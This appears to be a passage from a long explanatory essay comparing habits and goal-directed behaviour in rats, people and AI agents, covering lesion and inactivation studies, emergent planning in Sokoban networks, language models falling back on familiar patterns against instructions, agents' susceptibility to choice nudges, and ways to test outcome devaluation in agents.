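*Optogenetic dissection of medial prefrontal cortex circuitry* describes experiments in which Smith and Graybiel trained rats to run a T-shaped maze for rewards until devaluing the rewards no longer changed the rats' behavior. They then silenced the infralimbic cortex during each run, which lasted about three seconds. This blocked the habit after an average of three runs, and sometimes during the first, which left almost no time for new learning.

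Over the following weeks the rats developed a new habit. When the researchers silenced the same area again, the new habit stopped and the old one came back. So a brain can also keep a habit for weeks without showing it.

The infralimbic cortex also seems to matter while a habit is forming. *Investigating habits* reports that rats whose infralimbic cortex was silent on every day of overtraining later avoided the devalued goal, even though the area was working normally during the test. They behaved like rats that had never been overtrained.

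Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, recorded infralimbic activity in mice. The activity carried information about the outcome of pressing while pressing was goal-directed, but not once it was habitual. Silencing the area just as the mice pressed made their habitual pressing sensitive again to whether it produced anything. But animals can learn during that kind of test, so the result is less clear evidence that the mice had kept their old knowledge.

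Something similar happens when rats find their way through a maze. In 1996 Packard and McGaugh trained rats in a plus-shaped maze, always from the same starting arm, and tested them from the opposite arm after 8 and 16 days. On day 8 most healthy rats went to the place where the food had been, and on day 16 most made their usual turn. But when the researchers silenced the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, on day 16, the rats went to the place again, so they still knew where it was. Like the older maze experiments, this one shows how the rats found their way but doesn't show whether they wanted the food.

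### Evidence from people

Researchers can rarely silence these areas in people, so most of the human evidence comes from brain scans. A 2018 review, *Habits and goals*, assigns habits to a circuit linking the putamen, the thalamus and motor areas, and choices based on value to a network linking the prefrontal cortex and the caudate. The putamen and caudate correspond roughly to the lateral and medial parts of the rat's dorsal striatum.

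In Tricomi's snack experiment, people trained in a brain scanner, and one part of the putamen responded more strongly to the images as they practised. This finding is consistent with the animal work but adds little to it, because brain activity can change with practice for many reasons without causing a habit, and later teams failed to repeat the experiment's behavioural result.

### Where the division breaks down

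The infralimbic cortex appears to be more than a habit area, because silencing it can also affect goal-directed actions. *Inactivation of prelimbic and infralimbic cortex* (2018) reports this effect after extensive training. In a University of Vermont dissertation, *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, rats learned a response that was goal-directed in one context and habitual in another. Silencing the infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed action into a habit, the reverse of what the earlier experiments had found.

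Perhaps the area supports whichever way of responding the animal learned more recently. That would fit the maze experiments, in which silencing the area stopped the new habit and brought back the old one. It would also explain why silencing the area usually stops habits, since in most experiments the rat learns what the lever produces before it forms the habit.

The division within the striatum is also less clear-cut than the lesion results suggest. *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* reports that neural activity in the two parts became more alike as rats were trained to press a lever, and that activity in either part had little to do with how sensitive a rat was to devaluation. But these rats were already insensitive on average early in training, so the recordings may have started too late to catch a change from goals to habits. *Acquisition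 of auditory discrimination mediated by different processes through two distinct circuits* finds that two circuits connected to the lateral striatum play different roles as a rat learns a single sound-discrimination task. Other work suggests that the rear of the dorsomedial striatum helps rats learn what cues predict as well as what their actions produce.

Even a perfect double dissociation wouldn't show what a habit consists of. Dezfouli and colleagues note that insensitivity to devaluation and the joining of actions into sequences depend on the same brain structure. Damage to that structure might remove a stimulus-response connection or break a sequence into single actions that the rat evaluates one by one. Either way, the rat would press less for spoiled food.

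Watson and colleagues think the habitual and goal-directed systems both compete and cooperate, so behaviour usually falls between purely habitual and purely goal-directed. Suppose a rat presses a lever ten times a minute for good food and six times a minute for spoiled food. Both systems might contribute to every press, or the rat might switch rapidly between them, so that when the food is spoiled it still makes six habitual presses a minute but omits the four it would have made for the food. The total number of presses in a session would be the same either way.

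### A network that plans without training in planning

Developers usually build an AI agent as a single network and train it to earn reward, so any separation between habits and goals has to develop during training.

Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, whose activations carry over from one step to the next and so act as a memory. They then fixed the weights and gave the network a version of the two-stage slot-machine task described earlier.

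The rare cases in which an option leads to the other option's usual machine show whether an agent stores a value for each option or plans. Suppose option A leads to machine 1 with a probability of 0.7 and to machine 2 with a probability of 0.3, and option B does the reverse. An agent chooses A, lands on machine 2 and wins. If it stores a value for each option, the win raises the value of A, so it becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner instead raises its estimate for machine 2. If that estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while machine 1 stays at 0.5, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the planner should switch to B.

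Wang and colleagues' network tended to switch, as a planner would. Its weights were fixed, so its latest reward could affect its next choice only through its memory. Through model-free training, the network had learned to use recent results in a way that looked model-based. Wang and colleagues suggested that the prefrontal cortex might develop similarly, with dopamine slowly adjusting its connections until its activity can learn quickly by itself. If they are right, part of the brain's ability to plan is also learned from reward.

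But a network could pass this test with four learned responses: choose A after a win on machine 1 or a loss on machine 2, and choose B after a loss on machine 1 or a win on machine 2. If the machine that each option usually leads to stays the same throughout training, reward will strengthen these responses. The agent would then switch at the right times without working out what either option leads to, much like the agent that learned what to do under each coloured lamp. So the behaviour alone is weak evidence of planning.

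### Looking for plans in Sokoban agents

Better evidence comes from inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on these puzzles with a model-free method. The network solved more puzzles when they gave it extra time to compute before its first move, which suggested that it used the time to plan.

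In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside the network by training simple classifiers, called probes, on its activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could predict much of the agent's route in advance, and their predictions became more accurate as the network computed for longer.

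A probe can pick up information that a network contains but doesn't use. To check for this, Bush and colleagues altered the activations so that they represented a different route. The agent often took the new route, even when it was longer than the one the agent would have chosen. So the represented route influenced its moves. Taufeeque and colleagues, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), worked out some of the mechanism in a similar network. Parts of that network extend possible paths square by square, both forwards and backwards, and the network plans for each box separately.

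This is strong evidence that model-free training can produce planning. It is also relevant to the belief criterion for goal-directed action, since the network represents where moves and pushes will lead. It provides much less evidence about the desire criterion, because the interventions changed the route but not the value of getting boxes onto targets. An agent could plan skilfully towards a target whenever it saw one and keep doing so after targets had become worthless.

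### Building in both kinds of control

Some researchers do build both kinds of control into an agent. *Simplicity versus adaptability*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), describes a 2024 system by Dongqi Han and colleagues at OIST and Microsoft Research Asia. They tested it in a simulated maze. Its habitual part chooses quickly from experience, while its goal-directed part plans using an internal model of the maze. The two parts learn together, and the system relies more on whichever is more certain.

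A simple calculation shows how this could produce habits. Suppose habit favours going straight ahead, planning favours turning 40° to the right, and the system averages the two directions, weighting each by one over its variance. Early in training, habit is erratic, with a standard deviation of 30° compared with 10° for planning, so the agent turns 36°. Later, habit's standard deviation has fallen to 5°, and the agent turns only 8°, even though planning hasn't changed.

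Han attributes animals' shift from goals to habits to this growing certainty. This explanation is close to Daw and colleagues', and it has the same difficulty with animals that don't become more habitual with training. Habits also help Han's agent plan. When it gets a goal it has never trained on, it combines behaviours it already has, so it doesn't need to consider every possible action. Because the designers supplied both parts, the simulation shows that the combination can work, but not that an ordinary network would develop it.

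### How far brains and networks differ

Brains may use different signals to learn habits and to learn the results of actions. *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation* (Faure, Haberland and colleagues, 2005) found that damage to a pathway carrying dopamine to the striatum disrupted habit formation. In a simple policy gradient method, the same reward scales the changes to every weight, whether the weight contributes to a reflex or to a plan. But many AI systems have more than one learning signal. The CoinRun agent's critic learned to predict reward while its actor learned to act, and a language model learns to predict text before it learns from reward.

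A rat's needs can also change the value of food without training. In the 2003 experiment, healthy rats that had eaten their fill kept pressing the overtrained lever but visited the food tray less. An AI agent has no hunger unless a developer supplies an equivalent. Even then, the network receives it as another input and has to learn in training that it matters.

Rats keep learning throughout a test, while most deployed agents have fixed weights. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because a network with a memory can adapt to new results without changing its weights, as Wang and colleagues' network did. But what it can adapt to depends on its training. The agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment had a memory and could observe its losses, yet it kept following a bad guide.

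Anatomy is perhaps the clearest difference between brains and trained networks. A researcher who finds that the dorsolateral striatum supports habits in some rats can look in the same place in other rats. A network starts with random weights, so training can put the same mechanism in different places in two networks, or spread it across many units. The mechanisms for habits and goals may still be separable. Mini and colleagues could weaken their maze agent's tendency to go to the cheese while strengthening its tendency to go to the corner, although both tendencies came from training one network on one reward.

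Researchers can also record every activation in a network, change a few of them, and rerun the agent from the same starting point, which they can't do with a rat. They could repeat the inactivation experiments this way on an agent that keeps pursuing something it has observed to be worthless. If suppressing certain activations made it stop, while it still pursued things that had kept their value, the agent must already have represented the change in value without acting on it.

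## Why do language models sometimes follow familiar patterns instead of instructions?

Someone who has moved house may head for her old address after work, even though she knows where she lives now and wants to go there. Like the professor who walks to his closed entrance, she has made an action slip. In an action slip, a practised response replaces the intended one, usually while the person is thinking about something else. In the 1970s the psychologist James Reason asked volunteers to keep diaries of their slips, and many entries described a familiar routine taking over from a less familiar one.

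The Stroop task creates a similar conflict. In 1935 John Ridley Stroop asked students to name the ink colours of 100 colour words, such as "red" in green ink. They took about 110 seconds, compared with 63 for naming the colours of 100 plain squares. When they read the words aloud instead, the mismatched ink hardly slowed them. The usual explanation is that people have had far more practice at reading words than at naming colours. They know the instruction throughout and mostly follow it, so their habit of reading mainly slows them down.

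A language model makes the same kind of error as the absent-minded commuter only if it has registered the instruction and can follow it, but produces a more common pattern anyway. If it misread the instruction or couldn't do the task, its error is more like the confused rat's.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held in 2022 and 2023 to find tasks on which larger models did worse, collected early examples of models following familiar patterns instead of instructions. One task was to write a famous quotation with a different last word, and models tended to give the usual ending. Another was to give the first digit of π after it had been redefined as 462, and models tended to answer 3. Some of these failures became less common again in even larger models. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues reported that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely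 sequence of words, but only 13% when it was unlikely. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones still make similar errors.

### Counting an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models that take images as well as text. They altered familiar pictures, for instance by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked the models to count. Five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. They averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered pictures, and 2.12% on animals with an extra leg. About three quarters of their answers on the altered pictures matched the familiar version.

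The models' perfect scores on normal pictures could come from having learned that pumas have four legs, rather than from counting. Vo and colleagues therefore looked inside a small open model. A probe trained on the output of the model's vision component distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26% of the time. The whole model was right only 49.71% of the time, because it answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal. So the network contained the information needed to tell them apart. But the model also scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, so knowledge about animals can't explain all its errors.

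Telling the five models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised their average to just 18.92%. Removing the background raised it to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers by more than half. The background seems to have prompted the familiar answers, much as the cinema may have prompted people to eat stale popcorn.

Examples and a warning helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini. Vo and colleagues showed each model a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Accuracy on animals rose from 9.52% to 60.81% for GPT-4.1, but only from 0.18% to 8.30% for o4-mini. Familiar answers fell from 97% to 13% of o4-mini's responses, but about 79% of its responses were now some other wrong number. If the familiar pattern had been the only obstacle, o4-mini should have answered correctly when it stopped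 following that pattern. GPT-4.1's errors therefore look more like slips than o4-mini's do.

GPT-5, a later model, scored 30.72% on the full test. It improved most at counting chess pieces, scoring 84.72% compared with 44.10% for the best earlier model. On animals it still scored only 4.76%. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar failure on other counting questions, where GPT-5 answered correctly for 93.2% of normal images and 15.1% of altered ones. But on industrial images it did better on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), so the tendency to give the familiar answer varies a good deal with the subject.

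In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 554 pairs of images that differed only in the number of some part, such as a giraffe with one head or five, and mostly kept the numbers small to make counting easy. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones, and 77% of the errors on altered images gave the usual number. Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The models overlooked missing parts much more often than extra ones.

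People scored 97.5% on the altered images, but each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which would hide occasional slips. The models' average is well above the 17.05% in the 2025 study, but the two tests use different pictures, so the difference doesn't measure progress. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for the main comparison. When they switched it on for four of the open models, accuracy on altered images rose by only 3.8 points.

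The researchers then tested whether models had the visual evidence but underused it. The attention a network gives each part of an image determines how much that part contributes to the answer. In two models, the relevant parts received more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones. Artificially increasing this attention in 14 open models raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. So the models had some evidence they weren't using, but this intervention recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

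It isn't clear whether larger models are more prone to these errors. Vo and colleagues found that the larger version of two open models gave the familiar answer more often. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in every family of open models but one.

### Reasoning back to the familiar problem

Instructions written in words match the Stroop task more closely. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that resemble famous ones but have much simpler answers. One puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, whose number normally grows every month, but makes the first pair permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model that wrote out long reasoning before answering treated the infertility as temporary and solved the usual problem. In another case, a model treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi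 problem" as a typo.

To exclude cases of misunderstanding, Jang and colleagues had another AI model check whether the early part of each attempt took account of the altered conditions. The following scores are the percentage of correct answers among the puzzle attempts that passed.

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66.2 | 51.7 |
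| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 | 69.4 |

Qwen's accuracy across all attempts also fell, from 67.7% to 37.2%, so its drop isn't a side effect of the check. All four models can solve many of these puzzles without extended reasoning, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the three clear drops.

Jang and colleagues also measured how much of the reasoning on the altered problems resembled the solution to the original problem. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the reasoning's paragraphs resembled that solution, then fell sharply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the resemblance grew as the reasoning went on.

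Stopping the reasoning early improved scores on altered problems but lowered them on the original ones. On altered problems from a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B scored 33% with unlimited reasoning and 54% when the researchers cut it off after 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). On the original problems, the same limit reduced its score from 75% to 31%.

A model that ignores a strange condition in a problem may be trying to help by correcting what looks like the user's mistake. If so, it is pursuing a different goal, as De Houwer's popcorn eaters may have been. Jang and colleagues tried three hints, which told the model either that the problem contained no errors or that it should follow the problem as written. With these hints, Qwen's score on the altered competition problems rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%. Treating strange conditions as mistakes may therefore explain some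 of Qwen's errors, but most of them remained.

At least one newer model is better at detecting when a familiar problem has changed. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on altered ones that don't need an inventive answer. A well-known alteration is to state that the surgeon who can't operate on a boy is his father, then ask who the surgeon is. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to plain reasoning on most of the altered riddles, while each of the other eight models still looked for an inventive answer on more than a third of them. All nine still differed in accuracy between the two kinds of riddle, partly because the genuine ones were probably in their training data. Models that could recite more of the genuine riddles also solved more of them.

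### When a common phrase outweighs an instruction

A calculation using log-odds shows how a model could register an instruction and still not follow it. The odds of one word over another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are positive when the first word is more likely and negative when the second is.

Suppose a user asks a model to complete the proverb "Actions speak louder than" with "drums". In the training text, the usual ending, "words", is 1,000 times as common as "drums", which gives it log-odds of ln 1,000, or 6.9. The instruction reduces this by 5. If the two contributions add up, the log-odds are 1.9, and the model writes "words" with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.9)), or 0.87.

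Suppose the same instruction applies to a phrase whose usual ending is only 20 times as common as the requested one. The log-odds are 3.0 − 5 = −2.0, and the probability of the usual ending is 0.12. The model can therefore follow this kind of instruction, but it fails with the proverb because the proverb is so familiar.

Anything else in the text can shift the balance. The sizes of the changes below are invented.

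| Text added to the original request | Change in log-odds | New log-odds | Probability of "words" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Stronger wording | −1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Stronger wording and two examples of altered proverbs | −4.5 | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| Reasoning that repeats the instruction | −3 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning that assumes the user made a mistake | +2 | 3.9 | 0.98 |

Stronger wording shifts the log-odds in the right direction, but "words" is still the more likely choice. This would explain why telling models to rely on the image helped so little. Adding examples reverses the choice, as it did for GPT-4.1 on many of the animals.

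Reasoning can help a model follow an instruction or lead it back to the familiar pattern, because each sentence the model writes becomes part of the text it continues. If an early sentence restates the instruction, later sentences are more likely to follow it. If an early sentence suggests that "drums" must be an error, later ones are more likely to discuss the usual proverb, and each one that does makes the usual ending more likely. This fits the failed attempts reported by Jang and colleagues, in which the model's reasoning drifted further towards the original problem. A real network may not add up influences as neatly as the calculation does, so the calculation shows only how such errors could arise.

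### Nudges

Cues with no long history in training can also strongly affect what a model does. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Cherep, Maes and Singh adapted a game that other researchers had devised for people. The player chooses between baskets of hidden prizes and can spend points to reveal a prize before choosing. A good player weighs the points each reveal takes against the chance of finding a better basket.

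*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers tested four nudges, which are changes in how a choice appears, on 14 models from the GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family. They preselected a basket, suggested one at random, made certain prizes cheaper to reveal, or revealed the prizes that would help a human player most. Each model completed at least 300 trials for each nudge.

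People accepted the preselected basket about 88% of the time, and several models accepted it at least 99% of the time. People followed 35% of the random suggestions made early in a game, and many models followed far more. When the cheaper prizes were misleading, people used them 57% of the time and most models 83% to 100% of the time. But the models weren't always more compliant than people, who followed 25% of late suggestions while some models followed only 7% to 13%.

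Some models earned about as many points as people did but chose very differently. These models did well when a nudge pointed to a good basket and badly when it pointed to a poor one. Extended reasoning sometimes made models less sensitive to nudges. Dolan reports an estimate that robust agents could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run.

A random suggestion gives the player no information about what a basket contains, so a player that follows one is clearly controlled by an incidental cue. This may not be a habit, though. Developers train models to do what users ask, and a model may treat a suggestion as a request. If so, it follows the user's words too readily, which is the opposite of the problem with the infertile rabbits. The game also took place entirely in text, and the effect may differ when an agent shops on a real website.

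### Are these errors slips or habits?

The counting and puzzle errors resemble human slips because the models mostly give the familiar answer rather than a random one, and are more likely to do so in familiar surroundings. But people can usually correct a slip once they stop to check. When Vo and colleagues asked their five models to double-check, accuracy rose by only 2.7 points. Extra time also has a less consistent effect on models. It helped people in Hardwick's experiment, but Qwen did better on altered problems when it had less room to reason.

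Slips are also only indirect evidence of habit in the sense of the lever experiments. When a person drives to her old address, or a model writes "words" instead of "drums", the correct response has changed but the outcome has kept its value, as in Hardwick's experiment. The driver, for example, still wants to get home. Reversal-learning tests, which switch the choice that earns a reward, come somewhat closer to outcome devaluation.

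A model can also learn a proverb by predicting text, before it receives any reward. Its preference for the usual ending is therefore closer to the repetition-based habits in Miller and colleagues' theory than to a lever press learned through reward.

Reward may still affect how models reason about puzzles. DeepSeek R1, which developers trained by reward to produce long reasoning, did worse on the altered puzzles than V3, the model it came from. That training could have strengthened a routine of treating every puzzle as hard. But Qwen3-32B can answer with or without extended reasoning using the same network, and its score fell even more when it reasoned. The difference between its two scores comes from the text it writes before answering, so a similar drop in R1 needn't mean that reward strengthened the familiar answers themselves.

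## Can an agent pick its goals by habit and plan how to reach them?

A driver who wants to get home may head for her old address out of habit. A person can also choose a destination out of habit and then plan the route carefully. If an agent works like this, its skill at finding new routes to a goal doesn't show that it still values the goal.

### Choosing a goal by its past value

*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) proposes that people select a goal by its stored value, then plan how to achieve it. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) illustrates the idea with a journalist's working day. Working out the results of every goal he could pursue that day would take him far too long. But consulting his editor, getting interviews and writing a draft have all worked out well before,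 so he can choose among them by their stored values. He then has to plan how to achieve the one he chose, because interviewing a president takes different steps from interviewing a dissident.

When an agent picks its goals by habit and plans how to reach them, habit and planning have separate jobs rather than competing to control the same action, as they do in arbitration. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) describes the sequence theory, which reverses these roles by having a goal-directed process select habitual sequences of actions.

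Cushman and Morris tested their proposal with a modified version of the two-stage slot-machine task. On each trial, people chose between two actions from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one, so a choice showed which state the person was aiming for. Each action also had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead.

Suppose someone chooses action 1, lands in green and wins. If they plan, they have no reason to change their preferences, because every action is equally likely to lead to green. If they store a value for each action, the win raises only the value of action 1. If they store a value for each goal, the win raises the value of aiming for blue, which also makes action 3 more attractive.

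| How the person chooses | Next choice is between 1 and 2 | Next choice is between 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full planning | No change | No change |
| Stored value for each action | More likely to choose 1 | No change |
| Stored value for each goal | More likely to choose 1 | More likely to choose 3 |

Kool and colleagues report that, in several experiments, a reward in the green state affected whether people later chose a different action with the same goal. Neither full planning nor a separate stored value for each action predicts this. But people might have treated actions 1 and 3 as interchangeable and stored one value for the pair, which would produce the same choices without anyone first selecting a goal. The experiments show that past reward influences which goal people pursue, but they didn't test whether people keep pursuing a goal that becomes worthless after training, as they would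 if the choice were a habit.

### Walking to a market for no reason

Suppose a woman walks to a market every Saturday because one stall sells bread she loves. She has a stored value of 5 for going to the market and 2 for staying at home with a book. During the week she hears the baker has retired. Nothing else at the market interests her, so a trip is now worth 0. On Saturday she finds her usual footbridge closed, looks at a map and works out a route there along the canal.

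This behaviour makes sense if she selects goals by their stored values. The news about the baker hasn't changed the stored value of 5, because she hasn't yet made a disappointing trip. So she still aims for the market, but uses her up-to-date knowledge of bridges and paths to get there.

Closing the bridge devalues a means, while the baker's retirement devalues the goal. Making one change at a time separates three ways she might be deciding:

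| How she decides | Only the bridge closes | Only the baker retires |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual route | Walks to the closed bridge | Crosses the bridge to the market |
| Habitual goal, planned route | Takes the canal path to the market | Crosses the bridge to the market |
| Planning throughout | Takes the canal path to the market | Stays at home |

Her walk meets the belief criterion for goal-directed action, since it depends on what she believes will get her to the market, but it doesn't meet the desire criterion. An experimenter who only closed the bridge might therefore conclude that she was fully goal-directed, while one who only removed the bread might conclude that she was following a fixed route and would be helpless if the bridge closed.

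With a learning rate of 0.1, she would make nine pointless trips before the stored value of going to the market fell below 2. A real person would probably stop sooner, because she can also ask herself why she is going.

The Sokoban networks, or an agent with shards that use planning, could be in the same position. Such an agent would find ways around obstacles to a pointless goal, so it poses a different safety problem from an agent with fixed responses.

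### Do rewarded goals become habits?

If people can have habitual goals, they should carry out those goals better than other goals, keep doing so after the rewards end, and find it harder to switch away from them. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues tested all three predictions in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (2024).

The researchers showed 86 people a cloud of moving, coloured shapes. Depending on a symbol in the middle of the screen, people had to judge whether the shapes were mostly pink or green, mostly circles or crosses, or mostly moving up or down. For each person, the researchers picked one of these three rules under which a correct answer had an 85% chance of earning a reward, compared with 15% under the other two. After six blocks of 96 trials, people took a six-minute break and did two more blocks, knowing they could no longer earn anything.

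The first two predictions held. People were more accurate and slightly faster under the highly rewarded rule. After the rewards ended, the odds of a correct answer were still 15% higher under that rule than under the others, and responses were 1.7% faster.

The researchers found no reliable loss of flexibility. Each short run of trials used only two of the three rules, so the researchers could compare how well people applied the colour rule, for example, when it alternated with the high-reward rule and when it alternated with the remaining rule. Accuracy was about the same in both cases. People were 1.45% slower when the high-reward rule was the alternative, but only while rewards were available. During that phase, switching away from the high-reward rule took no longer than switching between the other two.

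These results support the idea that reward has a lasting effect on how well people carry out a goal. They are much weaker evidence about how people choose goals, because the symbol determined the rule on every trial. Ballard and colleagues also consider it possible that people learned to try harder when they saw the symbol for the more highly rewarded rule. And a habit ought to interfere when someone needs to do something else, but there was no such interference here.

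The experiment may have missed a small loss of flexibility, or the training may have been too short to cause one. Ballard and colleagues also point out that their rules were fixed, whereas someone whose goal is to exercise can swim, run or lift weights. So the experiment didn't test the part of the proposal in which a person selects a goal out of habit and then finds a new way to achieve it.

### Planning that ends in stored values

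Planning and stored values can also share the work by distance into the future. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people plan a certain number of steps ahead and use a stored value for everything after that. With three steps of planning, the value of an action is:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q

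Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the person foresees at each step, and Q is the stored value of continuing from where the plan stops. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the person plans no steps, only Q is left and the choice is purely habitual, but Q hardly matters once they plan enough steps.

Suppose the woman's stored value of 5 is for arriving at the market entrance, the walk subtracts 1 by the bridge or 2 by the canal, and γ is 1. If her planning stops at the entrance, the two routes are worth 4 and 3. Both are better than staying at home, which is worth 2, so she goes. If she plans one step further, to the stall with no baker, the routes are worth −1 and −2, so she avoids the mistake and stays at home. If she had selected the market from habit before she began planning, more planning would only have improved her route.

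Keramati and colleagues tested their idea with a task in which two choices led to one of four final states. Each choice had a usual result, which happened 70% of the time, and an unusual one. Only one final state contained a point, and it stayed there for about five trials before moving. After a win, the three strategies favour different first choices on the next trial:

| Results of the two choices before the win | Full planning | One step of planning, then stored values | Stored values only |
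|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, unusual | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual, usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual, unusual | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one-step planning best explained the first choices, without a purely habitual strategy. One-step planning had more influence in the group with less time. However, the groups were small, and a direct comparison of choices after losses found no difference in one-step planning between the groups.

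Keramati and colleagues say Cushman and Morris's model can't explain these results. Someone who aimed for the same state again after a win would repeat the same first choice whatever the earlier results had been, just like someone using only stored values. This doesn't refute the idea that people select goals by habit in other tasks. Kool and colleagues say it is unclear whether people use the different combinations of habit and planning at the same time or switch between them as needed.

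Game-playing programs often combine search with stored values in this way. A chess program might search several moves ahead and then use a learned estimate of how good each resulting position is. If the aim changed to losing, searching further would help only if the search reached the end of the game and the program scored the result by the new aim.

### Which options come to mind

Past value may also affect which options a person considers. Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016) propose in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* that people think of a few options that have generally been good, then plan only among those. Someone cooking for a vegetarian might think of roast chicken first, because it has gone well at many dinners, and then reject it.

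Morris and colleagues ran eight experiments, including some on food choice. Whether people thought of an option depended mainly on its general value in the past, while its value for the current task guided their choice. Options with a high past value still came to mind even when they were unsuitable.

A person who decides this way can pass a devaluation test. The woman would think of the market, remember that the baker has retired, and stay at home. But she might never think of the new bakery by the station, because she has no history of buying good bread there. Habit would then limit the options she considers without making her pursue anything she no longer wanted.

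### How language models choose goals

Most experiments on language models give them a goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals in a potion-brewing game and compared them with 175 people. On each turn, the player picked one of six potions and then tried to guess its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The game showed whether the attempt had worked. After 144 turns, a surprise test covered all six potions and two new ones.

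The researchers tested Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, and four general-purpose models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played the game 50 times through text prompts that included its earlier choices and results.

People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54% of the time and spread their choices almost evenly across the six potions. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen repeated potions more often and preferred the easier two-ingredient ones. GPT-5 and Qwen brewed potions successfully more often than people did during the game, but their success rates dropped sharply in the surprise test because they had kept making potions they already knew. Gemini was the closest to people in how often it repeated a potion, and it got nearly everything right in the test on the original six potions. But its choices were less varied than people's,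 and it tended to favour the first potion on the list.

These results show that the models selected goals differently from people, but not that they did so from habit. Molinaro and colleagues didn't test for habit by making a potion worthless after a model had settled on it. If a model thought the aim of the game was to brew as many potions as possible, it would have a good reason to repeat a recipe that worked. The models may also have continued the pattern of choices in their prompts, as language models often do.

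Stored values from past success explain Claude's choices particularly poorly, because it repeated potions more than people did even though it succeeded less often. It may have been repeating its choices regardless of the results, or sensibly staying with one potion until it found the recipe. Favouring the first potion on the list looks more like a response to an incidental cue, but the models already had that tendency when the game began and didn't learn it through success there.

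Asking models to reason step by step made Gemini repeat potions less often than people did, but left GPT-5's choice of goals largely unchanged. Replacing the potions and ingredients with invented words made little difference, so the results don't depend on what the models had learned about potions from text. A researcher could test whether a model's choice was habitual by waiting until it had settled on a potion and then telling it that this potion was now useless. Changing the potion's recipe instead would test whether the model could find a new way to make it.

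## How could one test whether an AI agent's behaviour depends on its outcome?

A rat shows that its pellets have lost their value by leaving them uneaten. A language model that brews potions in a game can't drink them or fall ill from them, but a similar criterion works for AI agents. An outcome has lost its value if the agent stops choosing it when it could have it directly, without performing the trained action. This definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

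### Three ways to devalue an outcome

Suppose a developer trains a language-model agent to run a simulated workshop. Pulling a red handle makes a copper token, pulling a blue handle makes a glass bead, and both earn the same reward. A researcher now wants to make the tokens unwanted.

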